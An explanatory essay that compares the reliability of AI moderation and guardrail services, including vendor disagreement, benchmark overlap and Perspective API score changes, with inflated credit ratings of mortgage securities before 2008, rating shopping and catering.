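A deployer that switches vendors changes which comments get flagged, even if it keeps the same rules. On the harmless half of Civil Comments, Google Cloud's service flagged 58.4% of the texts and Perspective, which also belongs to Google, flagged 3.3%, so they must have disagreed about at least 55% of them. By the same reasoning, they disagreed about at least 19% of the toxic half. In total, they disagreed about more than 18,000 of the 50,000 comments.

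In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models. Every system judged the same statements, which combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase. Mistral's service was the most likely to call them hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. The systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about statements on education, class or personal interests, and they varied widely on statements about Christians. Developers have worked on bias around race and gender for years, but may never have decided whether an insult to people without a degree counts as hate.

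The spread is also wide among guardrail models that developers can run themselves. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, gave 18 of them the same 1,993 prompts and calculated F1, a score that is high only if a model catches most unsafe texts and most of what it flags is unsafe. Scores ranged from 40% to 91%. Age explains part of this, since the first version of Meta's Llama Guard scored lowest. But the fourth generation of Llama Guard scored 67%, lower than the larger third-generation model at 73%. Kang and colleagues also found that newer models in a series covered more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones. Three other AI models set the labels in *TRACE* by majority vote, so a high score partly reflects agreement with those three.

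When two services disagree about whether a text is hateful, at most one matches a given label. The disagreement doesn't show which service is right, or whether the label is the best reading of the text. If their definitions of harm differ, both services may be applying their own correctly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Classifiers usually do better on text that resembles their training data, and public datasets are an obvious source of that data. A good score on a public test may therefore overstate how well a service will handle a deployer's own traffic.

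*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that detects attempts to manipulate a language model. The product reached an F1 of 0.92 on a test of 50 texts that partly overlapped with public material, but only 0.71 on 200 texts that it had not seen. An older detector from another developer fell from 1.00 to zero. These results are weak evidence because the two tests cover different tasks and the product's own makers ran the comparison. They also tuned the cut-off on the first test, where the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have given 0.77. The error rates imply that half of the 200 texts were harmless, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. That is close to the product's 0.71, and it suggests that the older detector's zero was due in large part to the cut-off.

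The 2025 audit provides better evidence. Perspective's AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. Amazon's service also scored 97% on Civil Comments, but between 73% and 79% on the others. Harder datasets alone should have lowered every service's score, but OpenAI's was 87% on Civil Comments and between 81% and 87% on the others. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues had already suspected that Amazon trained its service on the Civil Comments data. Amazon does not disclose enough to confirm this or rule it out.

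Jigsaw's documentation reported an AUC of 97% to 99%. The auditors' results on Jigsaw's data matched this figure, but it was a poor guide to performance on other texts.

### Perspective API and scores that expire

A test result can also go out of date when the vendor changes the classifier. The best-documented case is Perspective, which researchers used for years as a standard measure of toxicity.

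In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore about 100,000 text prompts that other researchers had scored with it before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). At the same cut-off of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). A forum that removed everything above 0.5 would have removed far fewer such posts in 2023 than in 2020 without changing its settings.

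The change also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models partly by how much toxic text they produced, as measured by Perspective. It had scored older models with older versions of the service. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because the share of its outputs rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although OpenAI had done nothing to make it safer. HELM had been running for only about six months, and the researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain shifts of this size. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but said it could not announce every one.

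Perspective's scores were also easy to misread as probabilities. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic, and the texts are otherwise similar, the same score would mean a chance of about 2%, because harmless comments are much more common there.

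Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering customers no direct help in moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that later services can be compared with it. They warn that OpenAI's free service could create the same dependence, because the model behind its "latest" name can change. Using the dated version avoids part of the problem for as long as OpenAI keeps it running.

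Jigsaw gets much of this criticism because it disclosed more than its competitors did. It published documentation, training data and its finding that its classifier, Perspective, rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than services that outsiders can't inspect.

### Estimating errors on private messages

All these audits rely on texts that someone has already labelled. Deployers need to know how often the service is wrong about their own users' messages, which privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model that receives a message and the guardrail's decision, then estimates whether the decision is correct. No person has to read the message, and the second model doesn't need access to the guardrail's workings.

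Three Microsoft researchers ran three guardrails on 13 public datasets and recorded which decisions were right. They prepared a checker to predict this on 12 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating the process for each dataset. The simplest alternative is to assume that the guardrail is always right. For the weakest guardrail, that assumption was correct 58% of the time, while the best checker was correct 84% of the time. For the other two, the figures rose from 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%.

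The best checkers used GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, with ten worked examples. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a much stronger model. Each test dataset was kept out of the examples, but GPT-5.4 could have been trained on these public texts. A stricter version, in which the checker receives only a scrambled fingerprint of the message, changed accuracy by between -0.5 and +3.1 percentage points, which is almost no improvement.

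Smaller checkers also estimated the probability that each decision was right. These estimates were poorly calibrated. Even in the best case, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points, so a deployer can't average them to find out how often its guardrail fails. They were more useful for ranking decisions. A deployer that accepted only the decisions rated most likely to be right, and tolerated errors in 10% of those, could keep 24% to 36% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail. It would have to send the rest to a stronger model or, where privacy rules allow, to a person.

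Results varied a lot across datasets. For one guardrail, no version of the checker beat simple trust on more than 8 of the 13 datasets. Faulkner and colleagues also used open models as stand-ins for commercial guardrails, so it is unknown how well the method works on Azure, Bedrock or OpenAI's service.

### Error and motive

An audit can show that a service misses a third of hateful texts, but not whether the vendor intended that. The same error rate can result from poor training data, a narrow definition of hate or a vendor's decision to loosen the service to please customers.

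Google's high rate of false positives goes against the idea that sellers always prefer lenient grades, but it is hard to infer intentions from errors. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the rate might reflect deliberate caution, assuming that a human moderator will review whatever the service flags. Google may also have set the cut-off badly. The audit used posts and test sentences, so it did not test how the service grades replies from Google's own models.

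Comparing free and paid services doesn't help much either. During the audit, OpenAI and Perspective were free, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged for use. The free services flagged fairly little harmless text on most datasets, but so did Amazon's, and Google's flagged the most. With only five vendors, which also differ in their training data, definitions and cut-offs, nobody could isolate the effect of payment.

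To find out whether payment affects scores, a researcher would have to test the same texts under different levels of commercial pressure. Neither the 2025 audit nor Poly-Guard was designed to do this. An outsider could try part of it, for example by submitting the same texts through a small account and a very large one, or by resubmitting them after a major customer had publicly complained about false positives. Commercial pressure might not explain a shift in the scores, because vendors also retrain their classifiers for ordinary reasons. The most direct evidence would be a vendor's internal records of why it moved a cut-off and which customers had asked for the change.

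## Inflated ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Researchers have seen more of credit raters' work than of moderation vendors' work. Two researchers obtained a rating agency's own model results and compared them with the grades it issued. Much of the research on inflated ratings concerns securities built from American home loans. Manns (2013), in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, puts sales of subprime mortgage securities, which are backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit records, at about $1.7 trillion from 2001 to 2006. Agencies typically rated 80% to 95% of a deal AAA. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports that the agencies later downgraded the securities issued from 2005 onwards by three to ten notches on average, depending on the year of issue.

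### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank pools a billion dollars of risky mortgages and sells bonds funded by the borrowers' payments. It ranks the bonds so that $150 million of them absorb losses first. The holders of the other $850 million lose nothing until the pool has lost 15% of its value, so an agency may rate their bonds AAA even though none of the mortgages is nearly that safe. Bankers call this 15% cushion subordination. An agency that requires a larger cushion for the same mortgages is rating the bonds more strictly.

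The cushion works only if borrowers don't all default together. Take two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior bond that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the bond has a 1% chance of a loss. If both borrowers work at the same factory and would lose their jobs on the same day, the chance could be as high as 10%, although neither loan has become riskier.

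Agencies estimated this risk with models in which whether a loan defaults depends partly on a shared cause, such as house prices, and partly on the borrower's own luck. The correlation in such a model measures how much of the risk is shared. The table shows the effect of correlation in a simple version with a very large pool of loans, each of which has a 10% chance of default over seven years and repays nothing if it defaults. A tranche qualifies as AAA if its chance of a loss is at most 0.08%, the seven-year limit that *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) lists for Fitch.

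| Correlation | Largest share of the pool that qualifies as AAA | Chance of a loss on a tranche covering the safest 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 72% | 0.07% |
| 0.10 | 62% | 1.1% |
| 0.20 | 44% | 4.5% |

An agency that assumes a correlation of 0.05 between loans when the true figure is 0.10 will give a AAA rating to a tranche with more than ten times the permitted risk. It can make this mistake even if it judges every individual loan correctly.

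Banks then pooled lower-ranking tranches from many mortgage deals and divided the new pool in turn into tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Some CDOs held tranches of other CDOs. A thin BBB tranche can lose everything if mortgage defaults rise moderately, so a national fall in house prices could wipe out many of a CDO's holdings at once. The agencies also based the CDO's cushion on the ratings of the tranches inside it, so any mistake in those ratings carried over to the CDO's rating.

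*Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research by Jeon and Lovo (2013), reports that roughly 60% of such structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. It also reports that Fitch's 2007 model assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if prices fell by 2%. By July 2008, prices in 20 American cities had fallen by 19% in 18 months, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023).

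### Standards from 2001 to 2007

Ashcraft and colleagues tested whether a AAA rating meant the same thing throughout the mortgage boom. Their sample of 3,144 deals, containing 12.1 million loans, covered nearly 90% of the deals issued between 2001 and 2007. Some were subprime and the rest were Alt-A, a category of loans to borrowers who had better credit records but often supplied little proof of income.

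To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, the researchers predicted defaults for each half-year's deals with a model fitted only to earlier data. The model used the kinds of information the agencies also had, such as credit scores, loan size relative to house value and recent changes in local house prices. They then compared each deal's cushion with its predicted defaults, allowing for other protections such as insurance.

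Rating standards tightened until the end of 2004, when cushions were larger than the change in risk alone would explain. From early 2005 to mid-2007 the mortgages became much riskier, but the cushions in subprime deals stayed about the same size and those in Alt-A deals shrank slightly. Adjusted for risk, the cushion fell by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals. The subprime fall was nearly three quarters of the average subprime cushion of 17.6%, although the paper describes the fall as around half the average cushion for both types of deal.

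Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of the decline. An agency could defend ignoring this slowdown, because agencies try to keep ratings stable through booms and recessions. The other half came mostly from worse loans, which this defence doesn't cover. The agencies may also have reacted late because they relied on old data, since few of the loans made from 2003 to 2005 defaulted early. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore describe their results on incentives as inconclusive, even though the decline coincided with the busiest and most profitable years.

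The ratings reflected some of the risk, since deals with larger cushions against losses generally had more defaults. But among deals with the same cushions, a 10% higher predicted default rate went with 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals with many poorly documented loans did even worse throughout the period, including the years before the boom. That persistence looks more like the agencies misjudging these loans than favouring clients. However, some models of rating shopping also predict more inflated ratings for securities that are hard to value.

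### Adjustments beyond the model

CDO ratings can be studied more closely because one of the three large agencies supplied data that included its own model's results. Griffin and Tang (2012) analysed 916 CDOs, comparing the largest AAA tranche that the model allowed for each one with the AAA tranche that the agency approved. They call the difference the adjustment.

The 2009 working paper found that the model allowed an average of about 63% of a CDO to be rated AAA, and that the agency added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustment was upward in 84% of cases and largest for the CDOs with the smallest model results. In the lowest fifth, the average AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the highest fifth it stayed at about 85%. As a result, CDOs with very different contents had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

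Griffin and Tang found that the analysts' adjustments were not explained by features the model ignored that could justify departing from it, such as a CDO's experienced manager or outside insurance. CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered more severe downgrades. If analysts had been correcting a model that was too harsh on some deals, the adjusted ratings should have held up at least as well as the others.

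The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA. Griffin and Tang conclude that, given both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, the lowest investment-grade category.

By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in their sample were still intact. The mortgage securities themselves did much better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* puts the average loss on AAA mortgage securities at 2.3% by 2013, and finds that the subprime ones did particularly well. It calls the misrating of AAA securities "modest" and disputes that improper ratings of mortgage securities were a major cause of the crisis. This is compatible with the decline in standards, since the lower tranches, which took losses first, could shrink and still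 protect most AAA holders. The CDOs had bought those lower tranches. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets.

### Payment by issuers

Everyone in the mortgage market used the issuer-pays arrangement, so the mortgage data alone can't show what would have happened if investors had paid. The 1970s provide a comparison, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P didn't until July 1974. For the four years in between, a bond's issuer paid for its Moody's rating while investors paid for its S&P rating.

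*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers instead of investors. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which eliminated the difference. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The increase saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

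Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same switch and finds that the agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default than those paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. An issuer that pays for its rating may share confidential information with the agency, and good news should raise the rating. This could explain part of the pattern across bonds, because an issuer with more to gain has more reason to share good news. The evidence from the 1970s shows that payment by issuers raised ratings, but not how much of the increase was inflation.

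*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) separates the client's interests from the borrower's risk more clearly by examining corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 Disney credit line, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. An agency concerned only with accuracy should ignore these differences in cost.

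Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when a downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of 26% from the average. The effect appeared within the life of a single loan, after the borrower had agreed to the terms, and was stronger among the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared after a sharp drop in commodity prices, when affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their troubles. This is strong evidence that agencies protect paying clients even when the product is a simple loan. The behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no improvement found after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings.

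Large clients had more influence over rating agencies in the mortgage market than in the corporate market. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) reports that no single client supplied more than 1% of an agency's business when agencies mainly rated corporate bonds. But in 2007 six investment banks arranged more than half of all mortgage securities, and each could credibly threaten to take a stream of deals elsewhere. A former managing director at Moody's testified that a manager would lose his job if market share fell even slightly.

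*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found signs that rating agencies treated large issuers more favorably. From 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers, and the large issuers' securities later fell further in price. Investors seem to have suspected that a AAA rating meant less when the issuer was large.

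### Competition and reputation

If clients can pressure an agency, more competitors may increase the pressure. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, which turned a market dominated by Moody's and S&P into one with three serious competitors. As Fitch grew, the other two agencies' ratings rose, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. But Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't prove that competition caused these changes.

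Competition can also raise standards. Jeon and Lovo note that when S&P began rating insurers, which only A. M. Best had rated until then, it applied stricter standards than Best did. A newcomer can gain customers by being lenient, but it can also make its good grades more valuable by being strict, provided that the people who rely on the grades notice the difference.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, used a formal model to examine the agencies' defence that they have a reputation to protect. In the model, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or only maximises profit, so they judge it by how its past ratings turned out. A security with a poor rating never reaches the market, and the agency earns no fee. A profit-maximising agency that sees a bad security must therefore weigh the fee it would earn from a good rating against the trust it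 may lose later.

Suppose, to simplify, that an agency earns a $1 million fee for a false AAA rating and has a 20% chance of being exposed. Honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the agency more than $5 million in future profit. An agency with a large business in ordinary corporate bonds has a lot of future profit to lose, but one that depends on complex securities has less, because staying honest would also mean giving up the fee on every bad deal.

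Mathis and colleagues show that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products are its main source of income, the agency is too lenient at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. Jeon and Lovo explain that a trusted agency can charge more for a high rating, so a good reputation also makes inflating ratings more profitable.

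The model fits the boom in some ways. Coffee notes that structured products overtook corporate bonds in volume around 2002 and became the agencies' main source of profit. Mathis and colleagues also report that, other things equal, the AAA share of subprime securities rose over the eight years before their paper. That rise is hard to reconcile with Ashcraft and colleagues, who used a larger set of deals and a detailed adjustment for risk and found that standards tightened from 2001 to 2004. The model explains the years from 2005 to 2007 better than it explains the whole boom.

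In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) instead defend the issuer-pays arrangement, using a model in which the threat to an agency's reputation is enough to keep ratings sound, although some distortion remains because issuers can hide ratings they dislike. They place more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. The two models differ mainly in whether an agency has enough future income at stake, which can vary between agencies and over time.

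### Error or incentive

Banks sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 and almost none after 2007. S&P then had no new subprime fees to win, but it still had thousands of old ratings to correct. Lucas argues that its ratings stayed far too high even without the prospect of new fees, so payment by issuers cannot fully explain why they were inflated.

In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of 400 bonds in a set of market indices would lose some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, and 24 of those AAA. In July, the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to be worthless, 39 of which S&P rated investment grade. All 257 eventually became worthless. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill because decades of easy fees had given the company little reason to develop it.

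Lucas wrote those UBS forecasts himself, and he compares S&P with forecasters who turned out to be right. But market prices support him. By April 2008, they implied losses of 85% to 94% on the indices' BBB- bonds. A better objection is that S&P still had other incentives to avoid downgrades. It rated other products for many of the same banks, and a mass downgrade would have been an admission that its earlier ratings were wrong. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P over those earlier ratings, and the company paid $1.5 billion to settle. Investors who needed high ratings to satisfy their own regulators wouldn't have welcomed downgrades either. The episode shows that removing one fee doesn't produce accurate ratings, but fees may still have affected ratings when they were available.

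The strongest evidence that the inflated ratings were not purely errors comes from inside one agency. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions that two of its departments made about the same CDOs. The ratings department, which handled new business, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored existing ratings. The market collapse of 2007, changes in the CDOs' contents and delays between the reports did not explain the gap. A shared mistake about house prices would not explain it either, because it would have affected both departments. CDOs that had received the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

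Error and incentives probably explain different parts of the failure. Nearly everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall, and an honest agency using the same models would still have given AAA ratings to many securities that failed. But error doesn't explain why analysts kept increasing the AAA share of the deals for which their own model allowed the smallest share, or why a downgrade became less likely when it would cost a client more. Incentives may also have prolonged the errors. An agency that earns the same fee with a poor model has little reason to pay for a better one, and a former S&P executive testified that the company repeatedly delayed an updated mortgage model that would have required larger cushions against losses.

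Investors could have limited the damage by doing their own analysis. But *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) presents preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings more closely than was justified by how well the ratings predicted default.

### Could moderation grades inflate in the same way?

Four conditions made it easier for rating agencies to inflate their ratings of mortgage securities: a few customers supplied much of their business, inaccurate ratings took years to discover, the securities were complex, and the party that wanted a high rating paid the agency. Moderation vendors meet some of these conditions, but to very different degrees.

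Some vendors depend more on individual customers than others. Microsoft would lose little revenue if a homework company left Azure. A specialist vendor that earned most of its income from two social networks would be in much the same position as Moody's in 2007, and the SEC's limit on how much a rating agency can depend on one client does not apply to it. Either network might be able to ask for a looser classifier as well as a looser cut-off. A large AI developer that buys both moderation and cloud computing from the same company could also have more influence than its moderation bill alone would suggest.

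Mortgage defaults appear late, but anyone can then count them. Harmful replies often go unrecorded, so a lenient vendor might never be exposed as the rating agencies were in 2008. But auditors can test vendors on labelled texts without waiting for harm to occur. Concern for their reputations could therefore restrain vendors sooner than it restrained rating agencies, if audits are frequent and deployers act on the results.

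A single chat reply is much simpler than a CDO, so adjustments like those Griffin and Tang found would be easier to detect. Because Google Cloud returns both a score and a grade, customers could compare results to see whether similar scores produce different grades for different customers, but they could not see a bias that Google had built into the score.

The correlation problem also arises when a deployer combines filters. Suppose two vendors' filters each miss 10% of harmful replies, and the deployer blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If both vendors trained on the same public datasets and both filters overlook veiled threats, together they could miss close to 10%. A deployer that multiplies the two error rates without testing the filters together makes the same mistake as a rating agency that assumes too little correlation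 between mortgages.

Payment is the condition that fits least well, because a deployer is more like an investor who pays for ratings than a bond issuer. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models investors who pay for ratings in order to trade profitably and who want as much information as possible about the firm. An experiment reported in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) was less reassuring, as participants' ratings were biased towards the client's position in the rated company. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

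A deployer's interest in showing more replies and reviewing fewer is the equivalent of the investor's position. The deployer has most reason to press the vendor for leniency when an outsider, such as a school choosing a homework chatbot, will see the grade. A school that can't test the filter is worse placed than the sophisticated investors in the experiment, and is unlikely to notice if the vendor has become more lenient to keep the deployer's business.

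## Choosing the most lenient rater: commercial mortgage bonds and AI leaderboards

A deployer that shows a school a favourable grade does not have to say how many other raters it tried first, though that number matters even if every rater is honest.

Suppose several agencies rate the same bond without favouring the issuer. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch, so about two thirds of the ratings fall within a notch of the truth. An issuer that gets one rating and publishes it has the right grade on average. If it gets two and publishes the higher, its grade is 0.56 notches too high on average. The midpoint of the two ratings is right on average, and the higher rating is above it by half the gap between them, which averages 1.13 notches.

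The table gives the average error in notches when the issuer consults more agencies:

| Agencies consulted | Issuer publishes the best rating | Issuer publishes the best two and investors use the lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | -0.56 |
| 3 | +0.85 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +1.16 | +0.50 |

Investors can limit the damage by insisting on two ratings and trusting only the lower one, but an issuer can get around this by consulting enough agencies. If the agencies share some of their errors, the issuer gains less from shopping around, though the shared errors remain whichever rating it picks. When half of the variance in each agency's error comes from a mistake they all make, picking the highest of three ratings adds 0.60 notches instead of 0.85.

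If investors knew that an issuer had picked the best of three ratings, they could subtract 0.85 to correct for it, but they usually didn't know. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that before the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden. Investors who saw a single published AAA therefore couldn't tell whether the bank had consulted one agency or five.

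Issuers could shop for ratings for decades before the mortgage boom, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. In a model published in 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to the growing complexity of the securities. They assume that every agency is unbiased and that investors take published ratings at face value. Agencies nearly agree on a simple security, so an issuer gains little by seeking a second rating. Their ratings vary more when the security is complex, and the highest is well above the average.

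Suppose a rating costs $100,000 and each extra notch saves the issuer $200,000 in interest. If the agencies' errors have a spread of 0.2 notches, getting a second rating and publishing only the higher one raises the published grade by 0.11 notches on average. That saves about $23,000, so the issuer won't buy the second rating. With a spread of two notches, it saves about $226,000, and the issuer will buy it. Published grades can therefore become inflated without any agency lowering its standards, and more competing agencies would make the inflation worse.

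### Shopping and catering

The agencies in Skreta and Veldkamp's model never change their standards to please a client. A real agency that keeps losing clients to a more generous rival may loosen its standards, which economists call catering. If issuers had to publish every rating they obtained, investors could average them and undo the effect of shopping. That rule would do little about catering, because all the ratings would already be too high.

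The two practices should also leave different patterns in the data. If issuers shop among honest agencies, a security with only one rating is suspect, because other agencies may have refused to give the grade the issuer wanted. A security with two AAA ratings should be safer. If the agencies instead cater to issuers, a second AAA is much weaker evidence of safety.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, followed 30,499 securities that CDOs had bought, mostly tranches of mortgage deals, from issue until January 2008. As rating shopping would predict, securities with one rating were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, after adjustment for the year of issue and the type of security. The result depends on these adjustments, because without them 13% of securities with one rating were downgraded, compared with 22% of those with three. One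 possible reason for this reversal is that investors wanted more ratings for securities that were harder to judge.

S&P had issued about 70% of the single ratings. Its model for CDOs of company debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which allowed a smaller cushion against losses than other agencies would have required. When S&P updated its CDO criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible rating change, and 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P.

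Griffin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the CDOs themselves, using a sample of 2,790 issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. The odds of an "event of default", a failure to meet conditions set out in the prospectus, were 0.28 times as high for CDOs rated by only one of Moody's and S&P as for CDOs on whose AAA tranches both agencies agreed. Investors had expected the reverse and demanded an extra 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points of interest a year on CDOs with one rating, presumably because they suspected that the other agency had said no. On a typical deal, 0.04 percentage points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times the fee for a rating.

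These results conflict less than they seem to. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, using data that ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and followed their ratings until June 2010. When they repeated their analysis on CDOs that held asset-backed securities, the kind whose contents Benmelech and Dlugosz had examined, those rated by only one agency still did better. Issuers may well have shopped for ratings on some of the underlying securities. But most securities in both samples had at least two ratings, so shopping for a single lenient agency can't explain most of the collapse.

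Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs, which often differed for the same deal. On average, the agencies' estimates differed by 30% for default probability and 57% for correlation. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by about 10%. Yet in the larger sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too. Catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient competitor, can explain this agreement.

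The agencies narrowed the gap by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to its model's result. Moody's also moved towards S&P when S&P's assumptions were more generous, but only about half as far. The agencies didn't discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one of them what the other had said. A former managing director at Moody's testified that after he turned down one questionable CDO, the banker got the two AAA ratings he wanted by bringing in another agency.

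Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades at both agencies, as Griffin and Tang had found at one. This again counts against an innocent explanation. S&P also later downgraded a CDO further than Moody's did if S&P had originally judged the contents to be riskier. The agencies seem to have returned to the opinions they held before they matched their competitor's grade.

### Standard & Poor's after 2011

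The mortgage crisis involved several agencies and a collapsing market, so it is hard to isolate what one agency did to win business. A later episode in commercial mortgage bonds is easier to follow because S&P suddenly lost its clients in one part of that market but kept them in the rest.

Banks build commercial mortgage bonds from loans on offices, hotels, shopping malls and other business property. Months before a sale, a bank privately shows the deal to several agencies, and each indicates how large a cushion against losses it would require for a given rating. The bank then chooses which agencies to hire, and Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, points out that it can limit its choice to those offering the most favourable ratings. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares the process to an auction in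 which an agency's bid is its standard for AAA. Such an auction allows shopping, because the bank picks the most generous bids, and catering, because agencies know this and can loosen their standards to be hired.

In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated the ratio of a property's income to the payments on its loan. A hotel that earns $1.3 million a year and owes $1 million in payments has a ratio of 1.3, and a higher ratio makes the loan look safer. The new method tended to require smaller cushions against losses. According to the SEC (2015), S&P used it in 2011 to rate six deals and issue preliminary ratings on two more, while telling investors it was using another method.

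Investors started asking questions, and on 28 July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. This delayed the deal for weeks and angered the banks and investors. For more than a year, nobody hired S&P to rate "fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones, though it continued to rate other commercial mortgage bonds.

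In September 2012, S&P published new rating criteria that gave its analysts more discretion over the size of the cushion. Some people in the market called the criteria lenient. Within weeks, JP Morgan hired S&P for a fusion deal. It also hired three other agencies, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches between 2008 and 2014. They found that the agencies agreed on every tranche of every fusion deal before the withdrawal. Afterwards, S&P's ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, or between a fifth and a quarter of a notch higher when tranches that every agency rated AAA were excluded. The difference appeared only in large deals and for banks with a large share of the market, which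 were the clients S&P had most reason to want back. Outside fusion deals, S&P's ratings didn't change relative to the other agencies'.

S&P also regained some of its business, though not its earlier position. After September 2012, its market share was about 28 percentage points closer to those of Moody's and Fitch than it had been during the freeze. The published version of the study, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), also finds that S&P eased its standards and that the number of deals it rated partly recovered as it did so. Baghai and Becker don't claim to prove that the higher ratings brought the clients back, since S&P may also have cut its prices.

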